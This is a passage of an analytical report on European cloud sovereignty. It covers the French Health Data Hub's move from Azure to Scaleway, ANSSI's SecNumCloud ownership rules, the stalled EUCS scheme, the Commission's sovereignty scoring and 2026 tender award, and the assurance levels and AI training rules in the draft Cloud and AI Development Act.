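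Vilbœuf seemed more worried about a cut-off. He said that if Microsoft stopped sending updates, security updates would be the first to stop. Pseudonyms and encryption do not protect against that risk, which the 2020 ruling had not considered.

### Why the move came in 2026

The steps took very different lengths of time:

| Step | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the critics' application to the urgent ruling | 28 September to 13 October 2020 | 15 days |
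| From the minister's promise to the choice of a new host | late 2020 to 23 April 2026 | about five and a half years |
| From the SREN law to the choice of a new host | 21 May 2024 to 23 April 2026 | 23 months |
| From published requirements to the choice | 9 February to 23 April 2026 | two and a half months |
| From the choice to the hub's own copy of the SNDS | April 2026 to late 2026 or early 2027 (planned) | about 8 to 11 months |
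| Azure running alongside Scaleway | from April 2026 (planned) | 12 to 18 months |

The Conseil d'État's rulings from 2020 to 2024 all left Microsoft in place. The CNIL had more effect because it withheld the full copy for years, which put the hub at a disadvantage while it stayed on Azure, though the CNIL never ordered it to leave. The SREN law added a duty, but the government took no visible step to enforce it for the first year and a half.

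The hub attributes the switch to a usable French service finally becoming available. That is surely part of the reason, and Ghariani was specific about what had changed. But no offer in 2026 met all the requirements either. The hub accepted an incomplete one and planned to build around the gaps, and it is unclear whether anyone had asked in 2023 if an incomplete offer would do. If the 2023 test was whether a French provider could match Azure, and the 2026 test was whether the hub could manage with a French provider, then some of the apparent progress in the market was due to an easier test.

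I think French clouds improved and ministers, under pressure from the law and from parliament, also became willing to accept one that was good enough. Vilbœuf credited the recent progress to the health minister's push. But for five years before that push, ministers had wanted to leave Microsoft, or said they did, and had done little to find out what leaving would require. Once the hub wrote down its requirements and invited offers, it had a new host in seventy-three days.

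### Hospitals and the rest of Europe

The hub's new host does not settle where French patients' data will be, because much of the data researchers want is in hospitals. On 26 November 2026, the Cour des comptes published a report on hospital data warehouses, of which France has 54. The state's France 2030 investment programme supports 16 of them. According to What's Up Doc's *Données de santé* (2026), fewer than half of those 16 report any scientific publications from their data, and their long-term funding is still uncertain. According to Boero's *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (2026), the state has put €75 million into these warehouses, and the auditors acknowledged progress but found the work on sovereignty incomplete. The rules do not always require the most protected hosting for the warehouses.

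This weakens the case that the hub's move is a solution for health data in general. The hospital in Lyon may keep its own warehouse with any host that holds the HDS certificate, including one with an American parent, while the hub must look for a host that foreign law cannot reach, even though a patient's record is equally sensitive in both places. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* also took the auditors' report to confirm that the hub will no longer be the single point of access to the university hospitals' warehouses, so researchers may increasingly work with data that never reach Scaleway.

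The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that will let researchers request health data across borders, requires the bodies that grant access to keep the data in Europe. France also sought restrictions on foreign-controlled hosts but did not get them. Ghariani expects that the French body will want to refuse to share data with countries that protect it less, and that the refusals will end up in court. The Commission plans to settle the detailed security rules by mid-2027.

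The French government could remove the difference within France by requiring every health data host to have SecNumCloud qualification, but Ghariani advised against doing so immediately. In April 2026, 302 hosts had the HDS certificate and, by her count, nine had SecNumCloud. HDS hosts must now declare publicly whether non-European law applies to them, so hospitals can at least check this before choosing a host. The government expects to revise the HDS rules in 2027.

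## Certificates and tenders that test for foreign control

SecNumCloud, the qualification Scaleway did not yet have when it won the Health Data Hub's contract, began as an ordinary security standard. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published a draft for comment in 2014 and followed it in December 2016 with the first version that applied. It covered matters such as encryption, backups, the screening of job candidates and access to server rooms. Ownership became central only with version 3.2, dated 8 March 2022, which mainly added protection against non-European law.

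American orders reach a provider most easily through its parent company, so evaluators who want to protect data from those orders have to check who owns the provider.

### SecNumCloud's ownership rules

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires a provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. Shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 24 percent of its capital or votes individually, or more than 39 percent together. A provider with two non-EU investors holding 20 percent each would therefore fail, although neither breaks the individual limit. Indirect holdings count, so an American group cannot avoid the limits by buying through a company in Luxembourg. If the provider's shares trade on a stock exchange, ANSSI counts only the investors who have to declare their stakes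 under French law.

A small shareholder with special rights could still control a company, so ANSSI also forbids these investors to hold a veto or to appoint most of the board.

Foreign control can also come through suppliers. A provider may use a supplier that is based outside the EU, or that a non-EU company controls, only if the supplier has no technical means of obtaining customers' data or technical records such as logs and administrators' identities. The provider must also be able to keep the service running without the supplier, using its own skills or services available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier itself has SecNumCloud. The first rule protects against compelled access to data, and the second against a cut-off.

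The provider must store and process all data in the EU, and its administrators must work from there. Support staff may work from elsewhere if the provider lists what they can do and supervises their access from within the EU.

French officials often describe the result as immunity from non-European law, though ANSSI cannot make American law inapplicable. It concludes that no foreign parent can receive an order and no foreign supplier can carry one out. This is a strong protection in most cases, but the ownership rules cover a provider's shareholders and suppliers and do not forbid it to own a subsidiary in the United States. American investigators could order such a subsidiary to hand over any files it can open. Providers must, however, give customers on request the information they need to assess their exposure to non-EU law.

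### Qualification and its holders

ANSSI's *Processus de qualification d'un service* (2017) divides the procedure into four steps. The agency accepts the application, then a plan for the evaluation, then the evaluators' work, and finally decides whether to qualify the service. It may investigate the people behind the service. A qualification lasts at most three years and applies to one named service, so a provider can sell qualified and unqualified clouds at the same time.

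Qualification is slow. According to Scaleway's *SecNumCloud*, ANSSI accepted the company's application in December 2024 and its evaluation plan in July 2025. A year later, Scaleway still described the qualification as "not yet granted". The audits take only six or seven days at the start of a cycle and three or four for a follow-up, according to slides from a 2025 talk at OSSIR, a French association of security professionals. The speaker described relations with ANSSI as very good, but listed seven levels of signature between the officer in charge and the director-general. The speaker thought the process did not suit a company that wanted to qualify five to ten services a year.

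Most holders of the SecNumCloud qualification are French cloud companies. ANSSI (2025) qualified Cloud Temple's infrastructure service, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* also lists OVHcloud and 3DS Outscale. OVHcloud, the largest of them, announced on 1 September that its public cloud platform had also qualified (OVHcloud, 2026). S3NS, the Thales company that runs on Google's technology, qualified on 17 December 2025, and ANSSI attested that its service protects against non-European law (*Décision de qualification d'un service*, 2025). Orange expected a decision on Bleu, the venture that uses Microsoft's technology, in the first half of 2026.

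The qualification is now more valuable to the providers that hold it. The government issued the overdue decree under Article 31 of the SREN law on 14 April 2026, nine days before the Health Data Hub chose Scaleway. According to OVHcloud's announcement, the decree requires certified clouds for the sensitive data of the state and its operators.

ANSSI's definition also matters for AI. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, announced a larger partnership and promised "sovereign" AI to organisations with sensitive work. The word has a precise legal meaning in France, and Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, pointed out that the agreement did not meet that definition.

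### The failed attempt at a European version

France wanted the whole EU to adopt something similar. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the first draft of a European cloud certification scheme, the EUCS, in December 2020. According to EUISS (2025), the EU's own security think tank, the draft had three assurance levels and required providers only to disclose where data was located and which laws applied. After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to add a clause at the highest assurance level to keep data out of non-European jurisdictions.

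According to Inside Privacy, France, Italy and Spain proposed requiring providers certified at the highest level to have their headquarters in the EU and run their services from there, while Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands replied that such rules did not belong in a cybersecurity certificate. Accounts of Germany's position differ. EUISS counts it among the clause's supporters, and The Stack, a technology news site, lists it with Ireland and Slovakia among the states that wanted looser rules. Germany may have changed its position between the two accounts.

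ENISA's drafts then went back and forth:

- The May 2023 draft included data localisation and guarantees that European law would prevail. Twelve states led by the Netherlands opposed it.
- A later 2023 draft confined localisation to a new top level called "high+", as Skadden (2023), an American law firm, explained.
- The spring 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty requirements and the "high+" level with them. An earlier draft would have made American providers form a joint venture with an EU company. Under the new one they only had to provide information, DCD reported.

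The certificate was voluntary, but Skadden noted that another EU law, the NIS 2 directive, lets member states require important organisations to use certified services. A bank or power company in a state that did so could have lost the option of using an American cloud.

National officials met on 15 April 2024 to adopt the text, but France stopped them. According to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024), France questioned how the scheme could harmonise requirements across the EU while letting each state add its own sovereignty rules. France had reason to worry, since a European certificate without ownership rules might have displaced SecNumCloud. Belgium, which was chairing the ministers' meetings, proposed a compromise that would let non-European providers qualify at the highest level while still allowing states to impose extra requirements on some entities. Most states backed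 it, according to Nordot's *Decision on cloud certification scheme delayed to mid-July* (2024), but the decision was delayed again.

The certification group had still not given its opinion on the draft without the clause, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. In January 2026, five years after the first draft, the French government still described the EUCS as under discussion. By then the Commission had found a way to apply a sovereignty test without the member states' agreement, by using one for its own purchases.

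### How the Commission scores sovereignty

In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services for EU institutions. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) set out eight objectives for judging the bidders. Evaluators give each bidder a level and a score.

The Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels run from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and companies outside the EU have exclusive control. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain. At SEAL-3, foreign control is only marginal, and at SEAL-4 there is no foreign control over anything from the chips to the software. A bidder gets a level for each objective, and the lowest becomes its overall level. The buyer sets a minimum, and a bid that falls below it on any objective is rejected.

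The score ranks the bids that remain. For each objective, evaluators divide the points a bidder earned by the maximum available, multiply by the objective's weight, and add up the results:

Sovereignty score = Σ (points earned on objective *n* ÷ maximum points for objective *n*) × weight of objective *n*

Two invented bidders illustrate the effect of the weights. The first is a Dutch cloud company that builds its own software on open-source code but has been bought by an American fund. The second is a German company that has only European shareholders but relies much more on foreign software. The table gives the share of available points each earns, then the weighted result.

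| Objective | Examples of what counts | Weight | Dutch bidder | German bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | who decides, risk of a takeover, EU investment | 15% | 50% → 7.5 | 90% → 13.5 |
| Legal | exposure to foreign law | 10% | 20% → 2 | 100% → 10 |
| Data and AI | who holds the keys, where AI models come from | 10% | 90% → 9 | 80% → 8 |
| Operational | ability to run the service without foreign suppliers | 15% | 90% → 13.5 | 70% → 10.5 |
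| Supply chain | origin of hardware and software | 20% | 80% → 16 | 60% → 12 |
| Technology | open standards and open source | 15% | 90% → 13.5 | 50% → 7.5 |
| Security | certifications, EU security teams | 10% | 90% → 9 | 80% → 8 |
| Environment | energy use, recycling | 5% | 80% → 4 | 60% → 3 |
| **Total** | | 100% | **74.5** | **72.5** |

The Dutch company wins by two points. It loses eight points on law and six on strategy but makes up more than that elsewhere, mostly on technology and supply chain. A bidder with no legal points could still, in theory, score 90.

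The minimum level can prevent this offsetting. If the evaluators put the Dutch company at SEAL-1 on the legal objective and the buyer requires SEAL-2, they reject the bid despite its 74.5 points. If the company reaches SEAL-2, the offsetting works and it beats its rival. The result therefore depends on how demanding SEAL-2 is. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the tender, summarises the legal requirement at that level as isolation through separate entities and limited exposure to measures such as export controls. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law, which a company with an American owner would find very hard to show. A buyer that cares most about American warrants can require SEAL-3 on the legal objective and a lower level on the others, without changing the weights.

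The Commission says it gave legal sovereignty a low weight because the tender already contained other legal safeguards. In the Assemblée nationale's *Risque pour la souveraineté française concernant le cloud européen*, Bastien Lachaud, a French member of parliament, warned that providers under American law could make up for a poor legal result, and he wanted legal sovereignty to be a condition for staying in the tender. The minimum levels already do this to some extent, but SEAL-2 is a much weaker minimum than he wanted. The government replied that the framework concerned the Commission's own purchases and did not set policy for member states.

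### The April 2026 award

The European Commission (2026) announced the result on 17 April. It had set the minimum at SEAL-2 and awarded four contracts:

| Lead contractor | Partners or technology | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, both French | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | its own, as part of the Schwarz retail group | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | its own, as part of the iliad group | SEAL-3 |
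| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence and Mistral, on Google Cloud technology | SEAL-2 |

OVHcloud therefore takes part as Post Telecom's partner and does not lead a contract. The contracts are worth 180 million euros over six years, according to Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). That is about 30 million a year for all EU institutions, so the award matters mainly as a precedent.

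Only the Proximus group relies on an American company's cloud technology, although the others also use foreign chips. The Commission defended the choice, saying that non-European technology can reach the minimum level if European companies operate it under strict rules, and that a non-EU third party could not block the winners. However, the Commission's own guidance describes a SEAL-2 service as one that keeps running after a break with the technology's owner but no longer gets updates or security patches. Nobody could switch the service off from abroad, but it would become less safe every month. Vilbœuf had the same fear about the Health Data Hub and Microsoft.

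The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) reported that CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, had warned before the award that the scoring could produce such an outcome, and blamed the 10 percent legal weight. CISPE's members compete with the American companies, and the association has its own sovereignty certificate. Three French data-centre operators adopted the certificate in June, according to Clubic's *Des datacenters français adoptent un label cloud européen* (2026).

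Its diagnosis is probably wrong in this case. S3NS has a French majority owner and ANSSI's attestation on foreign law, so foreign law is unlikely to be its weakest point. Its dependence on Google should lower its score more under supply chain and technology, which together make up 35 percent of the total. The Proximus bid was eligible because the minimum was SEAL-2, and giving the legal criterion more weight would not have changed that.

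The French and European tests also give different results for the same companies. S3NS has SecNumCloud but its group reached only SEAL-2, while Scaleway reached SEAL-3 without SecNumCloud. ANSSI checks in depth whether a foreign supplier can access the data or stop the service, and accepts foreign software that meets those conditions. The Commission also gives credit for European technology, but it based its assessment on bidders' answers to 43 questions and the documents they supplied. It has since acknowledged that checking these declarations took a lot of work and that it should standardise the evidence. A buyer most worried about compelled access has more reason to trust ANSSI's certificate, while one worried about losing updates over several years might prefer SEAL-3.

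The Commission's test also covers AI models. Under the data and AI objective, evaluators consider how far models are developed, trained and hosted under EU control, and the guidance associates SEAL-3 with AI designed in the EU. A cloud that offered an American frontier model from a Paris data centre would do well on hosting but poorly on training.

### Security or protectionism

Many cloud customers also oppose ownership tests. European banks and clearing houses criticised the EUCS requirements, VnExpress reported, and DCD found customers arguing that the rules should be technical, not political. The think tank ECIPE estimated that "exclusionary" requirements would cost the EU between €29 billion and €610 billion of GDP a year. That range is so wide that it gives little idea of the actual cost, but fewer suppliers would presumably mean higher prices or worse services for some customers.

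ANSSI replies that foreign law is a security threat like any other. *Cloud computing* (2025), a threat report from CERT-FR, the agency's incident response centre, covers extraterritorial law together with criminal attacks and espionage. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government told parliament that qualified services protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and also help against cybercriminals. In another published answer, it said that it would judge an Amazon service by the same criteria as any other.

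Equal treatment is a weak defence of ANSSI, because its criteria exclude every company with an American parent, however secure the service. Its decision to qualify S3NS is better evidence in its favour, because S3NS uses Google's technology, which would have been an obvious target if the aim were only to keep American technology out.

The ownership ceilings are still a rough measure of legal risk. A Swiss or Norwegian shareholder counts the same as an American one, even though the fear behind the rule was mostly about American law. A French provider with an American subsidiary can pass. ANSSI could argue that the ceilings are practical because auditors can verify a shareholding much more easily than they can assess every country's surveillance laws.

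The protectionism charge is stronger against the Commission's framework, which gives bidders credit in their strategic score for investment, jobs and value created in the EU. These may be sensible aims for public spending, but they do not make it harder for a foreign court to obtain data. American providers now make a similar case against CADA. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) describes the draft as favouring their European competitors.

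### Changes of owner, and other limits of a certificate

A certificate describes a service as it was when evaluated. ANSSI follows up on each qualified service, but it cannot know what an American judge will decide about a supplier's control over data, or prevent a provider from depending on closed foreign software. Scaleway argues in an article on SecNumCloud that a qualified service can still lose its software updates and that its customers can find it very expensive to leave. Scaleway has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with S3NS and promotes its own use of open source, but the limitation is real.

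A provider can lose its ANSSI qualification if it is sold. It must inform ANSSI of a new owner without delay, and must tell its customers within a month about any change that might affect its protection against foreign law. ANSSI can then withdraw the qualification after giving the provider at least a month to respond. Customers may cancel without penalty and take their data with them in a usable format.

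These rules help, but a large customer cannot switch providers quickly. If its move took as long as the Health Data Hub expects its own to take, the customer could spend more than a year with a foreign-owned provider.

When the Commission's evaluators score a bid, they estimate how likely the provider is to be taken over. Abilian unofficially applied the Commission's questions to Clever Cloud and gave it 125 out of 125 on this point, because its founder controls it and all its capital is European. That may be accurate today, but the contracts last six years, and the founder could sell in that time. No provider can reach SEAL-4 while Europe depends on foreign chips. In its review of the tender, the Commission suggested relaxing that level, partly so that the levels would better separate providers that are vulnerable to a hostile takeover from those that aren't.

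Clever Cloud has proposed a contractual remedy, the "Ultimate Sovereignty Clause". Clever Cloud (2026) gives the example of a French data-management software company, on the market for over fifteen years, that an American investment fund legally bought in 2023. If the same happened to Clever Cloud, the clause would give a European public body access to the company's technical resources, according to Belfiore (2026) in *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte*.

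The clause goes further than a right to cancel, because customers might be able to stay on the same platform under different management. The public body would need to find engineers who understand the systems, and act before the new owner changes them or the existing staff leave. Some dependencies would remain, since Clever Cloud's Kubernetes service relies on FoundationDB, a database Apple bought. The company introduced the clause only in June 2026, and it will be hard to judge until a customer has to use it.

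## The four sovereignty levels in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

CADA would bind nearly every public body in the EU, from defence ministries to town councils, whereas the sovereignty scores in the Commission's tender apply only when the EU institutions buy cloud services for themselves. The draft, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, sets out four Union assurance levels. Public bodies could normally buy only cloud services that have reached the level their work requires. These levels are separate from the tender's SEAL levels, although both scales end at 4.

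A service must meet every criterion for its own level and the levels below it, so, unlike in the tender, good technology cannot make up for a poor legal result.

### The criteria in Annex II

The criteria appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In condensed form:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
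| **Company** | established in the EU | same, and its subcontractors too | same as level 2 | same as level 2 |
| **Machines** | in the EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | in the EU | in the EU | in the EU |
| **Staff** | no rule | in the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| **Technical support** | may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | only from inside the EU | only from EU residents, and from companies free of third-country control | same as level 3 |
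| **Cybersecurity** | state-of-the-art standards | certificate, at least "substantial" | certificate, at least "substantial" | certificate, "high" |
| **Third-country control** | allowed | allowed with proof of safeguards | forbidden, with an exception for approved countries | forbidden |
| **Non-EU software** | no specific rule | allowed with code audits and an exit plan | allowed with code audits and an exit plan | no effective control from outside the EU |

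The establishment rule excludes very few companies, mainly those that sell to Europe from abroad. An American group can form a subsidiary in Ireland, which passes if it has real offices, permanent staff and its own accounts in the EU.

Every level requires customer data to stay in the EU, including metadata and telemetry, the technical records that show who used a service and how it performed. At levels 1 to 3, a public body can explicitly request otherwise. Level 4 has no such exception, but its rule covers only data that officials have identified as sensitive in a risk assessment.

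Levels 2 to 4 would require a European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. That certificate doesn't exist yet because negotiations on the certification scheme, the EUCS, stalled over ownership rules. Until it does, national certificates would count, presumably including France's SecNumCloud. The Commission now wants to finish the EUCS as a technical standard and deal with sovereignty in CADA, which might settle the dispute over ownership rules or only move it to CADA.

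The Commission defines third-country control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through others, a definition borrowed from the European Defence Fund regulation. The proposal sets no fixed ownership ceiling like SecNumCloud's 24 and 39 percent. Auditors look at every owner with at least 5 percent of the capital or votes, at vetoes and board appointments, and at loans or long supply contracts that give an outsider similar power. A company in which an American fund holds 30 percent of the shares and no special rights could pass CADA's test but would fail SecNumCloud's. CADA's test more closely reflects who makes the decisions, but two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

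The software rules start at level 2, which requires the provider to give auditors a complete list of its software components. If a non-EU company supplies some of them, the provider must block any remote feature that could disrupt the service, let auditors examine the source code of the parts that matter for security, and have a plan for switching to alternatives. At level 4, no outside company may have effective control over a component's development, including which security problems get fixed first.

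Even at level 1, a provider controlled from a third country must guarantee that the country's laws do not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The Commission does not name any country, but China adopted such a rule in 2021. A Chinese-controlled cloud would therefore probably not qualify for level 1, though an American-controlled one probably would.

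The criteria do not cover hardware. Excluding chips makes level 4 attainable, unlike SEAL-4 in the Commission's tender, but a level 4 service could still depend on American export licences for its next servers.

### Self-assessment, audits and recognition

At level 1, a provider assesses its own service, publishes a statement of conformity and submits it for review, with evidence, to the authority in the member state where it has its head office. Small and medium-sized companies skip that review, and their statements are automatically recognised across the EU.

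For levels 2 to 4, the provider hires an independent auditing organisation. The auditor must not charge a fee that depends on the result, or have done related consulting work for the provider in the previous year. If the auditor's opinion is positive, the national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, an objecting state can refer the matter to the Commission, whose decision is binding. Once the authority recognises the service, its level is valid throughout the EU and the service appears in a public register.

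An auditor must review the result every year. The provider must report any material change between reviews, which would presumably include a new owner. Authorities can impose fines, and customers can claim compensation.

On paper this is much quicker than SecNumCloud. It may also be less strict, because providers choose and pay their auditors, who have a commercial reason to keep clients happy, whereas ANSSI itself decides who qualifies for SecNumCloud. Only the provider's home state can enforce the rules, and several American technology companies have their European head offices in Ireland, which opposed ownership rules in the EUCS. However, France could object to an Irish decision, and the Commission could overrule Ireland.

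### Risk assessments, deadlines and exceptions

Each member state would decide which of its public activities need more than level 1. Article 29 of the Commission's proposal would require each state to carry out a first risk assessment within one year of the law's entry into force, and to repeat it every two years or whenever necessary.

The assessment covers activities that help preserve public order. These can be in defence, policing, justice or border control, or in the critical sectors listed in the NIS 2 directive, which include health and energy. For each activity, officials choose level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data are and how much damage foreign access or an interruption would do. The Commission sets the method and can impose a different level if it finds a state's choice inadequate.

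The Lyon hospital works in one of these sectors. Its patient records might need level 2 or more, but only if French officials conclude that its work contributes to public order. If its current cloud did not meet the required level, the hospital would have to move within twelve months. That deadline looks tight, since the Health Data Hub expects its own move to take at least a year.

Article 30 turns the assessments into purchasing rules. Activities that matter for public order need a service at the level chosen for them, and everything else needs level 1. A buyer can depart from this in exceptional, justified cases:

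- The register has no suitable service, no reasonable alternative exists, and the buyer has not caused the problem by narrowing its requirements artificially.
- A similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids.
- Compliance would have a disproportionate cost.

The first exception resembles the Health Data Hub's defence of Azure. Unlike France's SREN law, Article 30 sets no deadline for switching once a suitable service appears. The condition about artificial narrowing could partly make up for this. If it had applied in 2023, French officials might have had to explain why only a provider that matched Azure was acceptable.

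### The 70 percent that stay at level 1

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report published by the think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) estimate that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would be at level 1. Because these activities fall below the public-order threshold, nobody would assess their data or their exposure to foreign governments against the Article 29 criteria. A city's social services, for example, may keep very sensitive files on families without their work counting as public order. The 70 percent figure is an estimate because no member state has yet done an assessment.

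Warso and Irion also fear that the framework will become a ceiling on sovereignty requirements. The Commission describes level 1 as a minimum in its explanatory notes, but Article 30 provides only that these bodies "shall use" services recognised at level 1. An American provider with level 1 recognition might therefore challenge a city that required level 3 for its family files. National rules such as the SREN law could face similar challenges, because the Commission wants to harmonise the field fully and regards diverging national approaches as an obstacle to the single market. This is not certain, since the draft does not explicitly ban stricter rules. Warso and Irion want the law to allow higher levels for activities unrelated to public order.

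### Associated third countries

Level 3 forbids third-country control, but the Commission can make an exception for providers from particular countries. Article 18 sets six conditions, and a country must meet all of them:

1. It has a relevant adequacy decision, the EU's finding that it protects personal data well enough.
2. It has no measures that let it control a provider in ways that conflict with EU rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
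3. It has no measures to make a provider disrupt a service or apply sanctions, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.
4. It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
5. Its market is open to EU cloud services.
6. It gives EU providers equivalent access to its own public contracts.

Annex II cites Article 19 for this procedure, but Article 19 covers self-assessment at level 1. The error is probably left over from an earlier numbering of the draft.

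The United States would struggle to meet these conditions. Its adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, covers only companies that join it and is under appeal. The CLOUD Act is hard to reconcile with the second condition, and American sanctions and export controls conflict with the third and fourth. Nine days after the Commission presented CADA, the United States government ordered the suspension of a leading American AI model for foreign users. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* calls the coincidence instructive. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are more plausible candidates. All three have adequacy decisions, and the Commission discussed its options with them while drafting the law.

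Read literally, the conditions might exclude every country, since most governments can order a company to stop a service in an emergency. The Commission would therefore need to use some judgment. Warso and Irion point out that the Commission could recognise a country after the law has passed, and they worry about its exposure to geopolitical pressure. They want a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. This seems reasonable, because a government that badly wanted recognition could threaten tariffs.

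### Three invented providers

Suppose three providers apply, all with their machines in the EU, suitable staff and the necessary certificates. The first is the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company. The second is a Belgian operator with European owners that runs licensed American cloud software in its own data centres. The third is a Finnish provider that uses its own and open-source software on American chips.

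| Provider | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irish subsidiary** | passes | disputed, under point (g) | fails on control, unless the US becomes an associated country | fails on control |
| **Belgian operator** | passes | passes if its American supplier cooperates | passes if its American supplier cooperates | fails on software |
| **Finnish provider** | passes | passes | passes | uncertain, because of open-source projects and chip drivers |

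The Belgian operator's American supplier must agree to open security-relevant source code to auditors, and the operator needs a tested plan for switching to other software. The auditors must also decide whether the supplier counts as a subcontractor. At level 2, the term covers any company with a direct contract that contributes to delivering the service, so the supplier might have to contract through an EU subsidiary and demonstrate safeguards of its own. At level 3, it covers only companies that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so a supplier that only ships software does not count.

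The Commission seems to have had ventures like Bleu and S3NS in mind. Under a note in Annex III, which lists the evidence auditors should ask for, joint ventures between an EU company and a non-EU one can qualify. The note appears in the part on software and refers only to "this level", which probably means level 3, the last one mentioned before it. The Belgian operator fails level 4 anyway, because the American company decides how the software develops.

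The Finnish provider gets furthest, and its American chips do not count against it because the rule excludes hardware. But the chips need drivers and firmware, which are software, and for AI chips most of this code comes from Nvidia. If auditors apply the level 4 rule to this code, a European cloud with Nvidia chips fails that level despite the exclusion. Warso and Irion similarly criticise the exclusion because dependence on foreign software and dependence on foreign hardware are hard to separate.

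Open-source software raises another question at level 4. The Finnish provider can copy and modify a project that an American company or foundation runs, but that company or foundation still decides what goes into the main version. The right to make a separate version might count as effective control if the provider has enough engineers to maintain it. A small provider probably does not have enough engineers to maintain its own version of a project as large as Kubernetes.

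### Whether an American-controlled provider can reach level 2

Point (g) of the level 2 criteria applies to providers under third-country control. The Irish subsidiary would have to demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures that ensure four things:

1. Its American parent does not use its control to limit the subsidiary's ability to deliver the service.
2. The parent and the American government cannot get access to customer data.
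3. They cannot interrupt the service or make it worse.
4. The parent does not make the subsidiary apply American sanctions, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.

There is a good argument that no American subsidiary can do this, since an American court may enforce an order against its parent even when a contract or European law forbids disclosure. In Annex III, the Commission advises auditors to look for evidence that the provider is unable to comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. The fourth result is also a problem for American subsidiaries, because American sanctions on Cuba and Iran apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

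The opposite argument is that the Commission must have expected some foreign-controlled providers to qualify for level 2, because level 3 forbids third-country control and level 2 does not. Warso and Irion conclude that level 2 would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers. But the Commission may have been thinking of Swiss or Japanese owners. In the recitals, the law's introductory paragraphs, it writes that the tailored versions providers have launched so far do not address the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption. It would be odd for those products to qualify for level 2 unchanged.

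Under Annex III, auditors who find third-country control should ask for proof that the Commission has approved the country, and this instruction is not limited to level 3. Read literally, it would keep the Irish subsidiary out of level 2 until the United States became an associated country. This seems more likely to be a drafting mistake, because Annex II has no such condition for level 2 and the list in Annex III is only indicative.

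The most sensible reading is probably that the Irish subsidiary can pass if its parent can no longer, in practice, read the data or stop the service. That depends on who holds the encryption keys, who can log in and who installs updates. If Parliament and the member states keep the current wording, the first American application will quite possibly go to the Commission after an auditor accepts it and France objects.

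### AI services, training data and weights

Under CADA, access to an AI system over a network is a cloud service, but recital 10 excludes the system itself and its underlying model from the definition. If the Lyon hospital used an American frontier model in a Paris data centre, the service delivering the answers would need a Union assurance level, but the model would not.

It is unclear whether the software criteria cover a model's weights, which neither annex mentions. CADA takes its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines it as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers that code reads, so a lawyer could argue that they are data rather than software. Another could reply that a list of an AI service's software would have to include the service's most important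 component.

If model weights count as software, a service built on a closed American model would fail level 4, because the developer controls the model's design and future versions. If they don't, a European cloud could offer that model at level 4, as long as it met the other criteria. An open-weight model would be a harder case, because the provider keeps its copy but the original developer still controls the next version.

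The rules for levels 2 and 3 also suit model weights poorly because they rely on source code audits. An auditor can read the program that runs a model, but reading the billions of numbers in its weights would not show whether the model has a hidden weakness.

Eligibility also depends on who operates the model. When Anthropic runs inference for Claude on Microsoft's cloud, it would probably count as a subcontractor, and its American ownership would disqualify it at level 3. A European cloud would avoid this problem if it ran a licensed copy without giving the developer any access, but an American developer would have to agree to hand over its weights.

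CADA's clearest rule on AI concerns training. At levels 2 to 4, nobody may use data generated by the service to train or fine-tune an AI system that a third country or a company established there operates, and the data may not leave the EU. Auditors should ask for:

- contract clauses that forbid such training and any use of the data to improve models or services
- diagrams showing where AI pipelines connect with customer data
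- records showing that building, testing and release take place in the EU
- model cards with the model's name, version and training sources
- records of what the provider has used each piece of data for

The third item could be a serious obstacle for American models if auditors apply it to the model as well as the software around it, since American developers typically build and test their models in the United States.

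Warso and Irion found two gaps in the training ban. It does not explicitly cover all customer data, such as the documents a hospital uploads, and it does not expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on customer data within the EU. The contract clauses in Annex III are broader and would help, but auditors use them as evidence for an existing criterion and cannot add a new one. The ban also refers to companies "established in" a third country, so the Irish subsidiary could claim the ban doesn't apply to a model it runs itself. Level 1, where they expect most public activity to stay, has no training ban, although data protection law still applies. Warso and Irion propose a simpler rule that nobody may train on customers' data without the public body's explicit permission.

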